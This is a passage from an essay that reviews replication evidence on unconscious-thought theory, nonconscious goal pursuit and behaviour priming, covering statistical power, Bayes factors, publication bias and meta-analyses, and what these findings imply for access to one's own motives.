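Nieuwenstein and colleagues also tried to fix the task's statistical weaknesses. Besides the mode of thought, factors such as memory, motivation and knowledge of cars affect which car a person picks. Most experiments compare separate groups of people who each choose only once, so two small groups can easily differ by chance. If the true effect size were 0.218, such an experiment would need 548 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If each person chose under both conditions, it would need 175. According to Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart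 after All*, the typical sample was about a tenth of the 399 people whom Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested.

The 399 were first-year psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run the original studies. Each chose a car and an apartment, one after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word searches, and the order varied. The students chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after distraction, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had a 99.7% chance of detecting an effect of the size that Strick and colleagues estimated. It also did not reproduce the 2004 difference between men and women, although the sample included 130 men.

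A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find it. Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

To calculate the bottom half of the Bayes factor, they had to specify how large an effect to expect. They based this on six experiments by proponents, in which people chose correctly 62% of the time after distraction but only 31% after deliberation. The Bayes factor was 7.83 in favour of no effect, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that there is no effect.

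That factor depends on the expected effect size. The proponents' experiments suggested a difference of 31 percentage points, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the factor would shrink if the expected effect were smaller. The observed difference of 3.7 points corresponds to a d of roughly 0.1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the large advantage that made the theory famous, but much weaker evidence against a tiny one.

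Distracted people scored about 62% correct in both the proponents' experiments and the replication, while deliberators scored 31% in the earlier experiments and 58% in the replication. The materials varied between experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the early results may have arisen because the original deliberators did unusually badly, not because distraction helped.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues then combined their result with those of the published experiments that used the same kind of task, giving 61 effect sizes. Of these, 45 were not significant, 12 significantly favoured distraction and 4 significantly favoured deliberation. The pooled g was 0.15, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.26, which looks like a small but real benefit of distraction.

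However, many small studies found a sizeable advantage for distraction, while few found an equally sizeable advantage for deliberation. If only chance made their results differ, they should scatter evenly on either side of the average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues corrected for this imbalance with a method called trim and fill, which adds hypothetical studies to make the scatter symmetrical. After they added ten, the pooled g fell to 0.018, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

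The correction assumes that the lopsidedness comes from missing studies, but nobody can check what unpublished studies found. Nieuwenstein and colleagues offer a plausible reason why studies might be missing. Journals find it newsworthy if distraction improves decisions but not if thinking does, and they can easily reject a small study that contradicts a published finding. Still, the experiment with 399 people is better evidence than the corrected average because it does not depend on guesses about unpublished work.

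Dijksterhuis did not accept the conclusion. He told Scientific American that psychologists had sometimes analysed their data poorly in the past, but that the meta-analysis would have come out differently if it had included every experiment on unconscious thought. He added that evidence for the advantage was growing quickly. His complaint has some merit, because Nieuwenstein and colleagues found 129 comparisons of distraction with deliberation and left out 48 that used other kinds of task, such as tests of creativity. The complaint is much weaker for choices between cars or apartments, where they excluded only 12 comparisons, for reasons such as instructions to memorise the facts. According to Scientific American, only one of the excluded experiments had claimed an advantage for distraction.

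Other psychologists were divided about unconscious-thought theory, the theory behind the task. Brian Nosek, who helped launch a project that was then challenging some well-known findings on behaviour priming, said he would be surprised if the theory did not hold up, because it fitted other current theories. David Shanks thought the evidence did not yet justify any conclusion in its favour.

Shanks had meanwhile helped to examine the theory in medicine, where some writers were already advising doctors to rely on unconscious thought. In an early experiment, clinical psychology students diagnosed two complex cases more accurately after four minutes of word puzzles than after four minutes of thinking. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined that result with three later studies of doctors and students and found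 no significant benefit. When they counted each independent group once, the average effect was d = 0.14, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.43. The interval includes a modest benefit, so this null result is less informative than the one from Amsterdam. The proponents had suggested that experts gain most from unconscious thought, but experts seemed to do slightly worse after distraction (d = −0.14) and novices slightly better (d = 0.24), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

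Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that publications on the theory rose steeply until 2011 and then slowly fell, while citations kept rising. Proponents have continued to defend the theory. *A Case for Thinking Without Consciousness* presents unconscious thought as a form of unconscious goal pursuit, and shifts the emphasis from minutes of distraction to problems that occupy people for months or years. People may well make progress on such problems between bouts of conscious work, but the longer timescale makes the claim harder to test, because it would be very hard to check that a scientist had not consciously thought about her problem for a year.

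### Opinions formed while reading

Most people may form an opinion of each car as the statements appear, before the three minutes begin. On this explanation, both groups later recall that opinion, and the deliberators perhaps also look for reasons to support it. Neither group has much left to decide, so they choose about equally well.

The time people take to deliberate fits this explanation. Half of the students in the Amsterdam study could stop deliberating whenever they liked, and they took 23 seconds on average. Those who had to wait the full three minutes said they had needed about 37 seconds. In both groups, people who chose correctly had not deliberated longer than people who chose wrongly. In one of the medical studies that Vadillo and colleagues reviewed, family doctors could think about each case as long as they wanted, and their median time was 7 seconds.

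Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues (2010), in *Is It Better to Think Unconsciously or to Trust Your First Impression*, tested the explanation by trying to stop people from forming early opinions. They showed 294 students the usual 48 facts about four apartments, and asked half to form an impression and half to memorise the facts. Within each half, some students rated the apartments at once, some after four minutes of deliberation, and some after four minutes of anagrams.

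Among students who had formed impressions, those who were distracted did better than those who deliberated, as Dijksterhuis would predict. But students who answered at once did just as well as the distracted ones, so working on anagrams had apparently added nothing. Deliberation seems to have made a good first impression worse. The students could no longer see the facts, and they answered only about half the questions correctly in a later memory test, so the deliberators were revising their opinions from poor recollections.

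The results reversed among students who had memorised the facts. Those who answered at once rated the best apartment only 7 points above the others on a 100-point scale, compared with 29 points among students who had formed impressions. Deliberation helped the students who had memorised the facts, but distraction did not, although they had learned before the anagrams that they would have to judge the apartments. These students had the most weighing left to do, but their ratings showed no sign that they had done any of it unconsciously during the four minutes of distraction.

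Dijksterhuis and Nordgren have some evidence against the early-opinion account. In the 2004 experiments, distracted people did better than people who answered at once, which should not happen if the distracted people were only recalling an earlier opinion. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren also report that seven minutes of distraction led to better choices than two. These findings are the best reason to think that something useful happens during the distraction. But Waroquier and colleagues did not find the advantage over immediate choice in groups of about 49, and Vadillo and colleagues found no reliable sign of it in medicine.

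### What the task can show about access

Even if deliberation and distraction lead to equally good choices, people may still be processing information unconsciously, because both groups could be doing so to the same extent. Dijksterhuis made this point in 2004, observing that thinking consciously does not stop people from also thinking unconsciously. Damian and Sherman (2013) argue more generally that instructions to think consciously or unconsciously probably each trigger both rule-based and intuitive processes. Comparing the two groups therefore does not isolate unconscious processing.

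The early opinion may itself depend on steps that people cannot report. In an experiment that Dijksterhuis and Nordgren cite, people studied advertisements in preparation for a memory test while 75 changes in the prices of five shares flashed up on the same screen. Afterwards they could not accurately describe the average returns, but they could identify the best and worst shares from their general feelings about them. They had somehow combined the numbers as they arrived. This process need not be as elaborate as unconscious deliberation. Banks (2021) contrasts the rich view of the unconscious with a narrower one, in which good intuitive judgement is what Herbert Simon called "analyses frozen into habit".

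So the failed replications remove a reason to believe that people carry on slow, sophisticated deliberation while attending to something else, but they do not show that the mind does nothing outside awareness.

Even a real advantage for distraction would not have shown that the deliberation lacked access. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define unconscious thought by where a person's attention is, not by what she could report. Someone interrupted during a word search might have been able to say which car she was leaning towards and why. The distraction was also incomplete. When Waroquier and colleagues asked students how much of their attention had gone to the apartments during the anagrams, the average answer was 24%.

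If the effect were real, the content version of the access requirement would also hold, because people read every fact consciously and knew they would have to judge the cars. Only the steps from the facts to the choice might have been inaccessible, which would be a problem for a process version of the requirement that applied to choices in general. The effect would not be a clear counterexample to Levy's view either, since all the facts about the cars had passed through the workspace.

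The task also leaves out the disputed part of reflective agency, because the experimenter tells people to judge some cars. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren emphasise how much this instruction matters. In one study, people read 18 descriptions of a man's behaviour and then did an unrelated task. Their memories became organised around his character traits only if they expected questions about him later. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe unconscious thought as serving a goal that the person already has, and in these experiments the goal came from the experimenter.

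Participants in the car experiment didn't have to ask whether they should want a good car, or whether they liked a flashy one because they wished to impress the neighbours. Even if they had unconsciously weighed all 48 facts perfectly, they would only have learned which car best suited the wants they started with. Similarly, suppose the envious reviewer had read her rival's paper, spent the afternoon on a crossword, and then had a sound opinion of its methods. She would have evaluated the paper without following the steps, and without yet examining her envy.

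## Pursuing a goal without knowing it

People in the car experiments knew their goal because the experimenter had given it to them. John Bargh, whose rudeness experiment Caruso cites, proposed in 1990 that a situation can activate a goal a person has not chosen, and that the goal can then guide her behaviour without her knowing it is active. If so, the envious reviewer could have been unaware both of acquiring her motive and of pursuing it.

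Someone with a nonconscious goal is supposed not to know that she is pursuing it at all. A more familiar kind of ignorance is being wrong about why one wants something. *The Unconscious Sources of Motivation and Goals* (Bargh and Gollwitzer, 2023) illustrates this with a 1974 study in which male hikers answered a young woman's survey questions halfway across a rickety bridge over a canyon. They were more likely to call her later than men she had met on a less frightening bridge. The usual explanation is that the hikers mistook their fear for attraction, so they knew that they wanted to call her and were wrong only about why. Several of the best-known experiments on nonconscious goals establish, at most, the hikers' kind of ignorance.

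### Goals, habits, reflexes and primed concepts

Bargh and Gollwitzer describe a host who drops a very hot dish while carrying it to the table, even though she wants to impress her guests. They think an unconscious motive has overruled her conscious one, but a withdrawal reflex, which does not depend on any idea of an outcome, would explain the accident just as well.

Habits are harder to separate from goals. *Does Goal Pursuit Require Conscious Awareness?* (Custers, Vermeent and Aarts, 2019) describes a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response that rewards first strengthened but that no longer depends on them. Someone who always showers when the alarm goes off may keep walking to the shower after the hot water has failed. If her goal were a warm shower, she would stop. By this test, the driver who absent-mindedly went to work at the weekend was probably acting from habit, since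 he had no reason to be there. Habits and goals can also work together. *Associations do not energize behavior* cites experiments by Aarts and Dijksterhuis in which habits ran automatically only while a relevant goal was active.

A primed concept is an idea that a recent experience has made easier to bring to mind. For example, people who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" faster. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) notes that psychologists have replicated this effect many times. But priming a concept does not necessarily give someone a goal. Someone who has just read "achieve" may have success on her mind without trying any harder to succeed.

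Psychologists therefore look for behaviour that a goal would produce but a primed concept would not. A primed concept soon fades, whereas a goal is supposed to grow stronger until the person attains it. People with a goal also persist despite obstacles, resume the task after an interruption, and try other means when one fails. Bargh and Gollwitzer credit the psychologist Kurt Lewin with first identifying persistence and resumption as signs of motivation.

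These signatures are evidence that someone has a goal, but not that she is unaware of it. A student determined to win a scholarship will show all of them and know what she wants, so experimenters need a separate test of awareness.

### The five experiments of 2001

In *The automated will*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) reported five experiments that tested for these signatures. In the first, 78 people did a word-search puzzle. For some, the list of words to find included seven related to achievement, such as "win", "strive" and "master". The others had neutral words such as "carpet" and "shampoo". Everyone then had ten minutes to find hidden words in three more puzzles, each with a theme such as food or bugs. Those who had seen the achievement words found significantly more. Harris and colleagues estimate the effect at d = 0.70, which is large for such a slight intervention.

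The second experiment primed cooperation. Participants played a game in which they fished from a shared lake and decided how many fish to put back. Those who had seen words about cooperation put back more, and so did those the experimenters had told to cooperate.

The third experiment added a delay to test whether the words had only changed how people saw the task. After the priming puzzle, some participants spent five minutes drawing their family tree, then either did more word searches or gave their impression of a person they had read about. The effect of the achievement words on impressions faded over the five minutes, as one would expect of a primed concept, but their effect on the word searches more than doubled.

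The last two experiments tested persistence and resumption. In the fourth, participants made words from a set of letters while the experimenter was out of the room, and a voice on an intercom told them when to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of those primed with achievement kept working after the signal, compared with 22% of the others. In the fifth, the experimenter interrupted a word task and then let participants choose between returning to it and rating cartoons, which was more fun. Of the primed participants, 66% returned to the word task, compared with 32% of the others.

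These results are more persuasive together than any one would be alone. Merely priming a concept might explain the better scores in the first experiment, but it would not easily explain why the effect grew over five minutes or why people gave up an enjoyable task to finish a duller one. This argument assumes that the results are real.

### Two attempts to repeat them

Harris and colleagues repeated the first experiment and the delayed word-search part of the third. Bargh no longer had most of the original puzzles, so they built new ones from the published descriptions. Participants drew a folded puzzle from a box and solved it alone, so that the experimenter could not know which words each person had received.

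| | Primed with achievement | Neutral words | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, 98 people | 17.81 words found | 19.36 | d = −0.24 (−0.64 to 0.15) |
| Five-minute delay, 66 people | 19.28 words found | 19.29 | d = −0.03 (−0.52 to 0.45) |

The primed group did slightly worse in the first replication, though chance could explain the difference. In the second, the two groups scored almost the same. If the true effect were 0.70, the first replication would have had a 93% chance of detecting it and the second an 80% chance. Both confidence intervals exclude an effect that large, but not a small one. With a true effect of 0.20, each replication would have had less than a 20% chance of detecting it, and the original experiment would have been even less likely to do so. Harris and colleagues also averaged the original result with that of their first replication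 and got d = 0.16, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.46. Even that may be too high, because publication bias could have inflated the original result.

Harris and colleagues suggest an ordinary explanation for the first 2001 result. Bargh and colleagues apparently used a single priming puzzle for each group. If the achievement words happened to run along the same diagonals as the words in the later puzzles, that group would have had better practice, whatever the words meant. Harris and colleagues used five layouts for each group to prevent this. They also noticed that some numbers in a graph in the original paper could not be right. Bargh agreed but said the errors were not in the analysis.

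Bargh suggested that the experimenter waiting outside the room might have mattered. That is possible, but other researchers have reported goal priming over the internet, where no experimenter is in the room either.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on cooperation, persistence and resumption in the same way. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the work of Harris and colleagues as the only attempt to replicate the paper. So persistence and resumption, the two signatures hardest to explain away, each depend on one experiment from a laboratory whose simpler result did not replicate. Bargh and Gollwitzer still consider goal priming robust, citing a meta-analysis of more than 350 studies, but according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), priming theorists have largely abandoned the field.

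### How an unnoticed goal could motivate someone

*The Unconscious Will* (Custers and Aarts, 2010) proposes a two-part mechanism for how reading "strive" might make people work harder. One part prepares an action and the other supplies the effort.

The first part relies on the ideomotor principle, an old idea that merely thinking of an outcome prepares the movements that usually produce it. People reach for a cup by thinking of the cup, without knowing which muscles they use. In an experiment that Custers and colleagues describe, participants learned that pressing one key produced a low tone and pressing another produced a high one. Later, hearing one of the tones just before responding biased them towards the key that had produced it. If a word or a scene can bring an outcome to mind in the same way, it can start a person towards that outcome without any decision.

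Custers and Aarts think the effort people put into an action comes from positive feeling that past experience has attached to its outcome, not from preparing the action. When something activates the idea of going out with friends, the pleasure associated with it acts as a reward signal that leads the person to make an effort. People who take no pleasure in going out may have the same idea without acting on it.

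One of their experiments separated the two parts. Young adults squeezed a handgrip on a signal. Some had first been shown words about physical exertion, flashed too briefly to read. These words alone only made people start squeezing earlier. When positive words such as "good" or "nice" accompanied them, people also squeezed harder and for longer. Custers and colleagues cite two later papers by Takarada and Nozaki as replications, and *Enhancing human strength via neural modulation*, a 2025 review, accepts that unconscious goals can raise people's maximum force.

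Money provides a more precise test because experimenters can vary the amount. In a 2009 experiment by Bijleveld, Custers and Aarts, participants saw a coin worth either 50 cents or 1 cent, sometimes clearly and sometimes too briefly to identify, and then had to memorise some digits to win it. The experimenters measured participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort. With five digits, pupils widened more for the 50-cent coin, even when people had not consciously identified it. With three digits, which took little effort, the coin's value made no difference. The hidden coin therefore affected people only when extra effort could help, rather than simply exciting them.

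Still, these participants knew they were playing for money, so their goal was conscious. Only the size of the prize was hidden. The experiment therefore supports the second part of the mechanism, that an unnoticed reward can change how hard people try, but not the idea that people can have a goal without knowing it.

Custers and Aarts describe the reward signal as the brain's way of assessing whether a goal is worth pursuing. The signal reflects how attractive an outcome is. It doesn't evaluate the motive, since an attractive outcome can be a bad reason to act. For Frankfurt's wanton addict, the drug presumably carries a very strong reward signal. The reviewer may also have felt some pleasure at the thought of her rival's failure, and on this account that pleasure would have driven her to write two pages of objections. When she evaluated her envy, she judged whether something that attracted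 her should move her, and nothing in the mechanism makes that judgment.

### How flexible are unnoticed goals?

Custers and Aarts stress that nonconscious goals are flexible, because a goal that could only set off familiar routines would be little more than one of Levy's action scripts. They cite a finding that people primed with achievement did better on a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. In another of their experiments, teenagers and young adults saw hidden words about socialising and then took a test of their skill with a computer mouse. They were told that if they finished in time, they could enter a lottery for tickets to a student party. The primed participants worked faster, especially those who had the most positive associations with socialising. A stored routine cannot easily explain this result, since the participants had presumably never used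 a mouse task to try to get into a party before.

In 2008 Eitam, Hassin and Schul made a more ambitious claim, that a nonconscious goal can help people learn their way around a new environment. In one task, participants ran a simulated sugar factory, changing the number of workers to reach a target output. The formula connecting the two was hidden, and people usually get better at the task without being able to state the formula. Participants primed with achievement words learned to control the factory better. This would be a problem for Levy, who thinks that unconscious behaviour draws on what people have already learned. But according to FORRT's *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments*, a 2015 replication found no significant effect, and the difference it observed was in the opposite direction. The replication was part of a project that repeated 100 published psychology experiments.

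In *Unconscious goal activation and the hijacking of the executive function*, Marien, Custers and colleagues (2012) tested whether a nonconscious goal impairs performance on unrelated tasks. Executive functions are the limited mental resources that people use to hold back a habitual response or keep track of a task. If a nonconscious goal uses these resources too, people should do worse at other things that need them. In six experiments, the researchers used subliminal words to activate a goal such as socialising or studying, then gave people an unrelated task. The primed participants were worse at suppressing habitual responses and at spotting errors in a text. The impairment was greater when the goal mattered to them personally, and about as large when they were conscious of the goal.

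Such a goal would be unconscious but still take effort, which fits Moors's view that the features of automaticity can occur separately. It would also be a problem for any theory on which only conscious contents can take up executive resources. However, no other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of this paper, which Bargh and Gollwitzer rely on when they say that unconscious goals use working memory. A more ordinary explanation is that a hidden word about parties might make people daydream about the weekend, and these conscious thoughts would cause them to miss errors. To rule this out, experimenters would need to interrupt people during the task and ask what they were thinking about.

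Some of the best evidence on the flexibility of unconscious goal pursuit suggests that it is limited. Zedelius, Veling and Aarts (2012) told participants at the start of each trial whether they could win the coin that was about to appear. A valuable coin that participants could see clearly improved their performance only if they could win it, but one shown too briefly to see improved their performance even if they could not win it. The hidden coin made people try harder, but they failed to combine its value with what they had just been told.

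Levy's first premise would predict this, since he holds that information has to be conscious to interact freely with whatever else a person knows. Custers and colleagues similarly suggest that a hidden reward gets only rudimentary processing, which boosts effort, whereas a reward that people notice can also enter into strategy and reflection. They relate this to Baars's workspace theory. One experiment about coins cannot establish a general limit on unconscious processing, but it is a reason not to infer from a few flexible-looking results that people can use everything they believe when pursuing a goal they haven't noticed.

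### What the tests of awareness could rule out

Participants in the 2001 experiments could see the achievement words, but Bargh and colleagues wanted to rule out that anyone had noticed a connection between the words and the later task. The usual method is a funnel debriefing, in which the questions start broad and become more specific. Harris and colleagues asked what the experiment was about, then whether one task might have affected another, and finally how the first puzzle could have been related to the later ones. Three of 106 participants worked out the connection in their first replication, and one of 72 did in the second. Harris and colleagues excluded all four from the analysis.

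These questions are about the influence of the words, not about the goal. All the participants had been asked to find as many words as possible, so one who was trying hard would probably have said so if asked. The people who turned down the cartoons did so deliberately, and could presumably have explained that they wanted to finish what they had started. Like the men on the bridge, they may have known their goal and been unaware only of what had prompted it.

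Custers and Aarts accept part of this criticism. Participants could see the words, and reading them might have led them to form a conscious intention to do well. Subliminal words are supposed to prevent that, but it is hard to be sure that nobody sees them. As Custers and colleagues acknowledge, the threshold of awareness varies between people and from moment to moment, and experimenters often measure it in a separate test under different conditions. A few people who glimpse the words on a few trials could produce the whole effect. The experiment with unwinnable coins is less open to this objection, since hidden and visible coins had different effects.

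Hiding the words does not guarantee that the goal stays unconscious, either. Someone might not see the word "party" but still notice that she feels like going out. To check for this, experimenters usually ask people afterwards how motivated they were. Custers and Aarts report that people who worked harder tend to say they were more motivated, but that priming does not change the answers. They infer that people did not become conscious of the primed motivation, and may have guessed how motivated they were from how they had behaved.

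The inference is weak because it depends on finding no effect in small samples. Suppose priming raises effort by d = 0.5, and effort correlates with reported motivation at 0.3. If people report the extra effort as they would any other, priming should raise reported motivation by only about d = 0.15. An experiment with 30 people in each group would detect this difference less than one time in ten. Experimenters would therefore nearly always find no significant effect on the reports, even if people were as aware of the primed motivation as of any other. People may also have forgotten by the end how they felt during the task, or not want to admit it.

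A better test would interrupt people while the goal was supposed to be active and ask them directly what they were trying to do. If they denied having the goal, or could not name it even with prompting, but their behaviour still showed signs of it, there would be good reason to call the goal unreportable. Neither funnel debriefing nor a question about past motivation comes close to showing this.

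### What would follow for activation and pursuit

If all these effects were real, people's goals would often be activated without their knowing the cause, and a word or a smile could give them a motive they had not chosen. They could also pursue a goal vigorously and adaptably while being wrong about why they were trying so hard. Better tests would still be needed to show that they were unaware of the goal itself. The coin experiments make a stronger case for a narrower claim, that people can respond to the size of a reward they have not seen.

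These findings would make the access requirement harder to satisfy, because people, like the interrupters Caruso discusses, would often be unable to judge an influence they did not know about. But the findings would not refute the requirement, which concerns evaluating and revising motives. A student who works hard because of a word in a puzzle could still ask whether the work is worth doing.

Bargh and Gollwitzer give an example of an unconscious goal. If you ask people at a conference what their most important goal for the trip was, they mention giving a good talk or seeing friends. Nobody says "to come home safely to your family", but everyone agrees as soon as someone suggests it. Bargh and Gollwitzer conclude that people pursue their most important goals unconsciously most of the time. Yet the travellers recognised the goal immediately, so they could access it when prompted, which is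 all the capacity version requires. Bargh and Gollwitzer also believe that people can control their unconscious motives, but only "once we become aware of them".

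## How much of the evidence for behaviour priming has survived replication

Goal priming is one kind of behaviour priming, the wider claim that an incidental word, picture or idea can change what people later do. In other kinds, the experimenter activates a stereotype or trait instead. The failed replications of the 2001 goal experiments would matter less if the wider claim were well supported, but psychologists have disputed it too since 2012.

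### The walking study

Bargh, Chen and Burrows published the most famous experiment in 1996, in the same paper as the rudeness experiment that Caruso cites. Students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and half of them were given words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", among the others. As each student left, an assistant with a stopwatch secretly timed the walk down the hallway. Students who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. Bargh, Chen and Burrows ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found effects of d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. An effect of 1.04 means the average primed student was slower than about 85% of the control group.

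In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and kept the experimenters from knowing which puzzle each student had received. The primed students averaged 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Doyen and colleagues then tested whether experimenters' expectations could have produced the original result. They told five experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and five others that they would speed people up. The first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew which puzzle each participant had received, and they timed participants with a stopwatch while the sensors also ran.

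| Experimenters expected primed students to be | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 seconds | 6.52 seconds |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 seconds | 6.73 seconds |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 seconds | 6.01 seconds |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 seconds | 6.43 seconds |

Primed students walked more slowly than unprimed students when the experimenter expected them to. When the experimenter expected them to walk faster, the stopwatch showed that they did, but the sensors showed no such difference. Students whose experimenter expected faster walking walked faster overall, whichever puzzle they had solved.

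Doyen and colleagues think the words still contributed something, because primed students were no faster than the others even when the experimenters expected them to be. That is possible, but the experiment had only 50 students, about a dozen in each group, so it is as small as the ones they criticise. It shows that experimenters' expectations can produce the effect, but not whether they did so in 1996.

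Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known who was primed. He also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, and that too many old-age words might have made the theme obvious. According to Replication Index, a blog by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, the Brussels team ran another replication in response, and it also failed.

In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues had already made the same comparison in two experiments and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. They presented this as a side issue in a paper about a different effect. Schimmack pooled the 15 tests of old-age priming available in 2012, corrected for publication bias, and estimated d = 0.42, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would have about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two such experiments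 would both produce significant results only about 4% of the time.

Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged Bargh and other leading researchers in 2012 to replicate one another's findings. They never did so together, and in 2017 Kahneman wrote that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies".

### Professors and hooligans

In another famous experiment, from 1998, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg asked people to imagine either a typical professor or a typical soccer hooligan, and then gave them a general-knowledge test. Those who had imagined a professor did 13% better. As Shanks, Newell and colleagues explain in *Priming Intelligent Behavior* (2013), the proposed reason was that thinking about professors leads people to use cleverer strategies, concentrate harder or feel more confident. In nine experiments of their own, they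 found no such improvement in test performance.

*Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) provided the decisive test, using a procedure developed with Dijksterhuis's help. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a professor or a hooligan and then answered 30 trivia questions. When Dijksterhuis and his colleagues first reran the experiment to check the method, the professor group's advantage shrank to 2–3%, and only men showed it. Forty laboratories in 19 countries then collected data, and 23 of them recruited enough men and women to meet the criteria fixed in advance. Among the 4,493 students in those 23 laboratories, the two groups' scores differed by 0.14%, and the effect was no larger in men than in women.

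This result is hard to blame on small samples or on hostile replicators who misunderstood the method. Other large projects have also failed to replicate priming effects. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) mentions two, one on whether reminders of money change behaviour and one on whether reading about hostile acts makes people judge a stranger as more hostile.

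### Who gets the effect to replicate

Any one replication can fail even when the original effect is real, so the overall record is more informative. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 priming experiments as closely as possible. The replications had about 30,000 participants in total, ten times as many as the original experiments. The original effects averaged d = 0.72.

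| Replication team | Attempts | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Defenders of priming have suggested that the original researchers have a skill others lack, or that the effects depend on unidentified details of the setting. The first suggestion would mean that more than 160 independent researchers all lacked the skill. If the effects depended on the setting, some independent teams should have happened on a favourable one, and the results should vary more than chance alone would produce. Mac Giolla and colleagues found almost no such extra variation.

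Selective reporting is a simpler explanation. Researchers who want their own finding to hold up may, without intending to deceive, stop collecting data when the results look favourable or leave a failed attempt unpublished. The successful replications also had a median of only 60 participants, compared with 132 for the unsuccessful ones. If the effects were real, the larger studies should have succeeded more often.

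The review has gaps, though. It covers published replications only up to 2019, and sceptics may have chosen to repeat the findings they most doubted. More importantly, Mac Giolla and colleagues had to leave out experiments that compared each person's responses under different primes, which defenders of priming consider their best evidence. Most reports of these experiments lacked the necessary statistics.

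### How selection can produce an average of 0.35

Analyses of the original experiments are more favourable to priming. In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues pooled 352 effects from 133 studies and found an average of d = 0.35, with stronger effects when people valued the primed goal. In 2023, Dai, Yang and colleagues, in *Priming Behavior*, analysed 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average of 0.37. They concluded that priming is real and robust.

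An average of this size does not require a real effect. Suppose that priming does nothing, and that psychologists run 1,000 experiments with 30 people in each group. A result is significant if d is above about 0.52. By luck, about 25 experiments will pass that mark in the predicted direction, with an average d of about 0.62. The other 975 will average roughly zero. If journals publish all 25 successes but only 19 of the others, the published average is:

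(25 × 0.62 + 19 × 0) / 44 ≈ 0.35

Nobody runs 1,000 experiments to publish 44, but flexible analysis reduces the number needed. If each researcher measures five unrelated outcomes and reports only one that works, the chance of a lucky success rises from 2.5% to about 12%. About 210 experiments would then be enough to yield 25 successes.

This example only illustrates what selection can do. In it, 57% of the published results are significant, whereas Schimmack puts the share in Dai and colleagues' collection at 38%. With 38%, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 0.24. An average of 0.37 would require smaller samples, non-significant results that also lean in the predicted direction, or some real effects.

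Dai and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for selection, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Effects included and assumption | Average d |
|---|---|
| All effects, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| Unpublished effects only | 0.26 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
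| Preregistered effects only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues prefer the third row to the fourth because their collection includes negative effects as well as positive ones. This is not a strong reason, because most priming experimenters predict a direction, and significant results in the wrong direction are probably harder to publish. But the fourth row is not an estimate of the true effect either, since the severity of the selection is an assumption. Another method, which Dai and colleagues consider more suitable, still gave an estimate of 0.14 when they assumed that significant results were 10,000 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones.

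They also warn against relying on the preregistered effects, because there are only 13 and most come from replications, where replicators also have some freedom in how they run a study. The warning is fair, since the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24. But the average is close to that of the 52 independent replications. Shanks and Vadillo add a wider comparison of psychological effects that had been studied both in a meta-analysis and in a preregistered project across many laboratories. In every case the meta-analysis gave the larger estimate.

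The word "robust" is also questionable. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticises Dai and colleagues for not saying what result to expect from a new experiment. Their own figures imply that true effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.4, which would put 95% of them between roughly −0.4 and 1.2. An average of such varied effects does not identify a procedure that an independent laboratory could use to produce the effect.

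### Does the value of the goal matter?

Custers and Aarts's theory predicts that a primed goal will motivate people only if they find its outcome attractive. Dai and colleagues found some support for this. Primes closely tied to a behaviour or goal, such as the word "achieve", had an average effect of 0.38 when experimenters left the value of the behaviour alone and −0.45 when they lowered it. Raising the value made almost no difference, with an average effect of 0.40.

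The evidence tentatively supports half of the prediction. About 89% of the studies did not manipulate value, and those that did came from the same selectively published literature.

Valued goals might have their clearest effects at work, where people have reasons to do well. A meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 in field studies, most of them in call centres. In a typical study, some employees see a photograph of a woman winning a race, and the researchers then measure performance, such as how much money each employee raises from donors. Shanks and Vadillo thought Chen and colleagues had chosen studies inconsistently. They assembled 13 effects from 683 people and found an average of 0.64.

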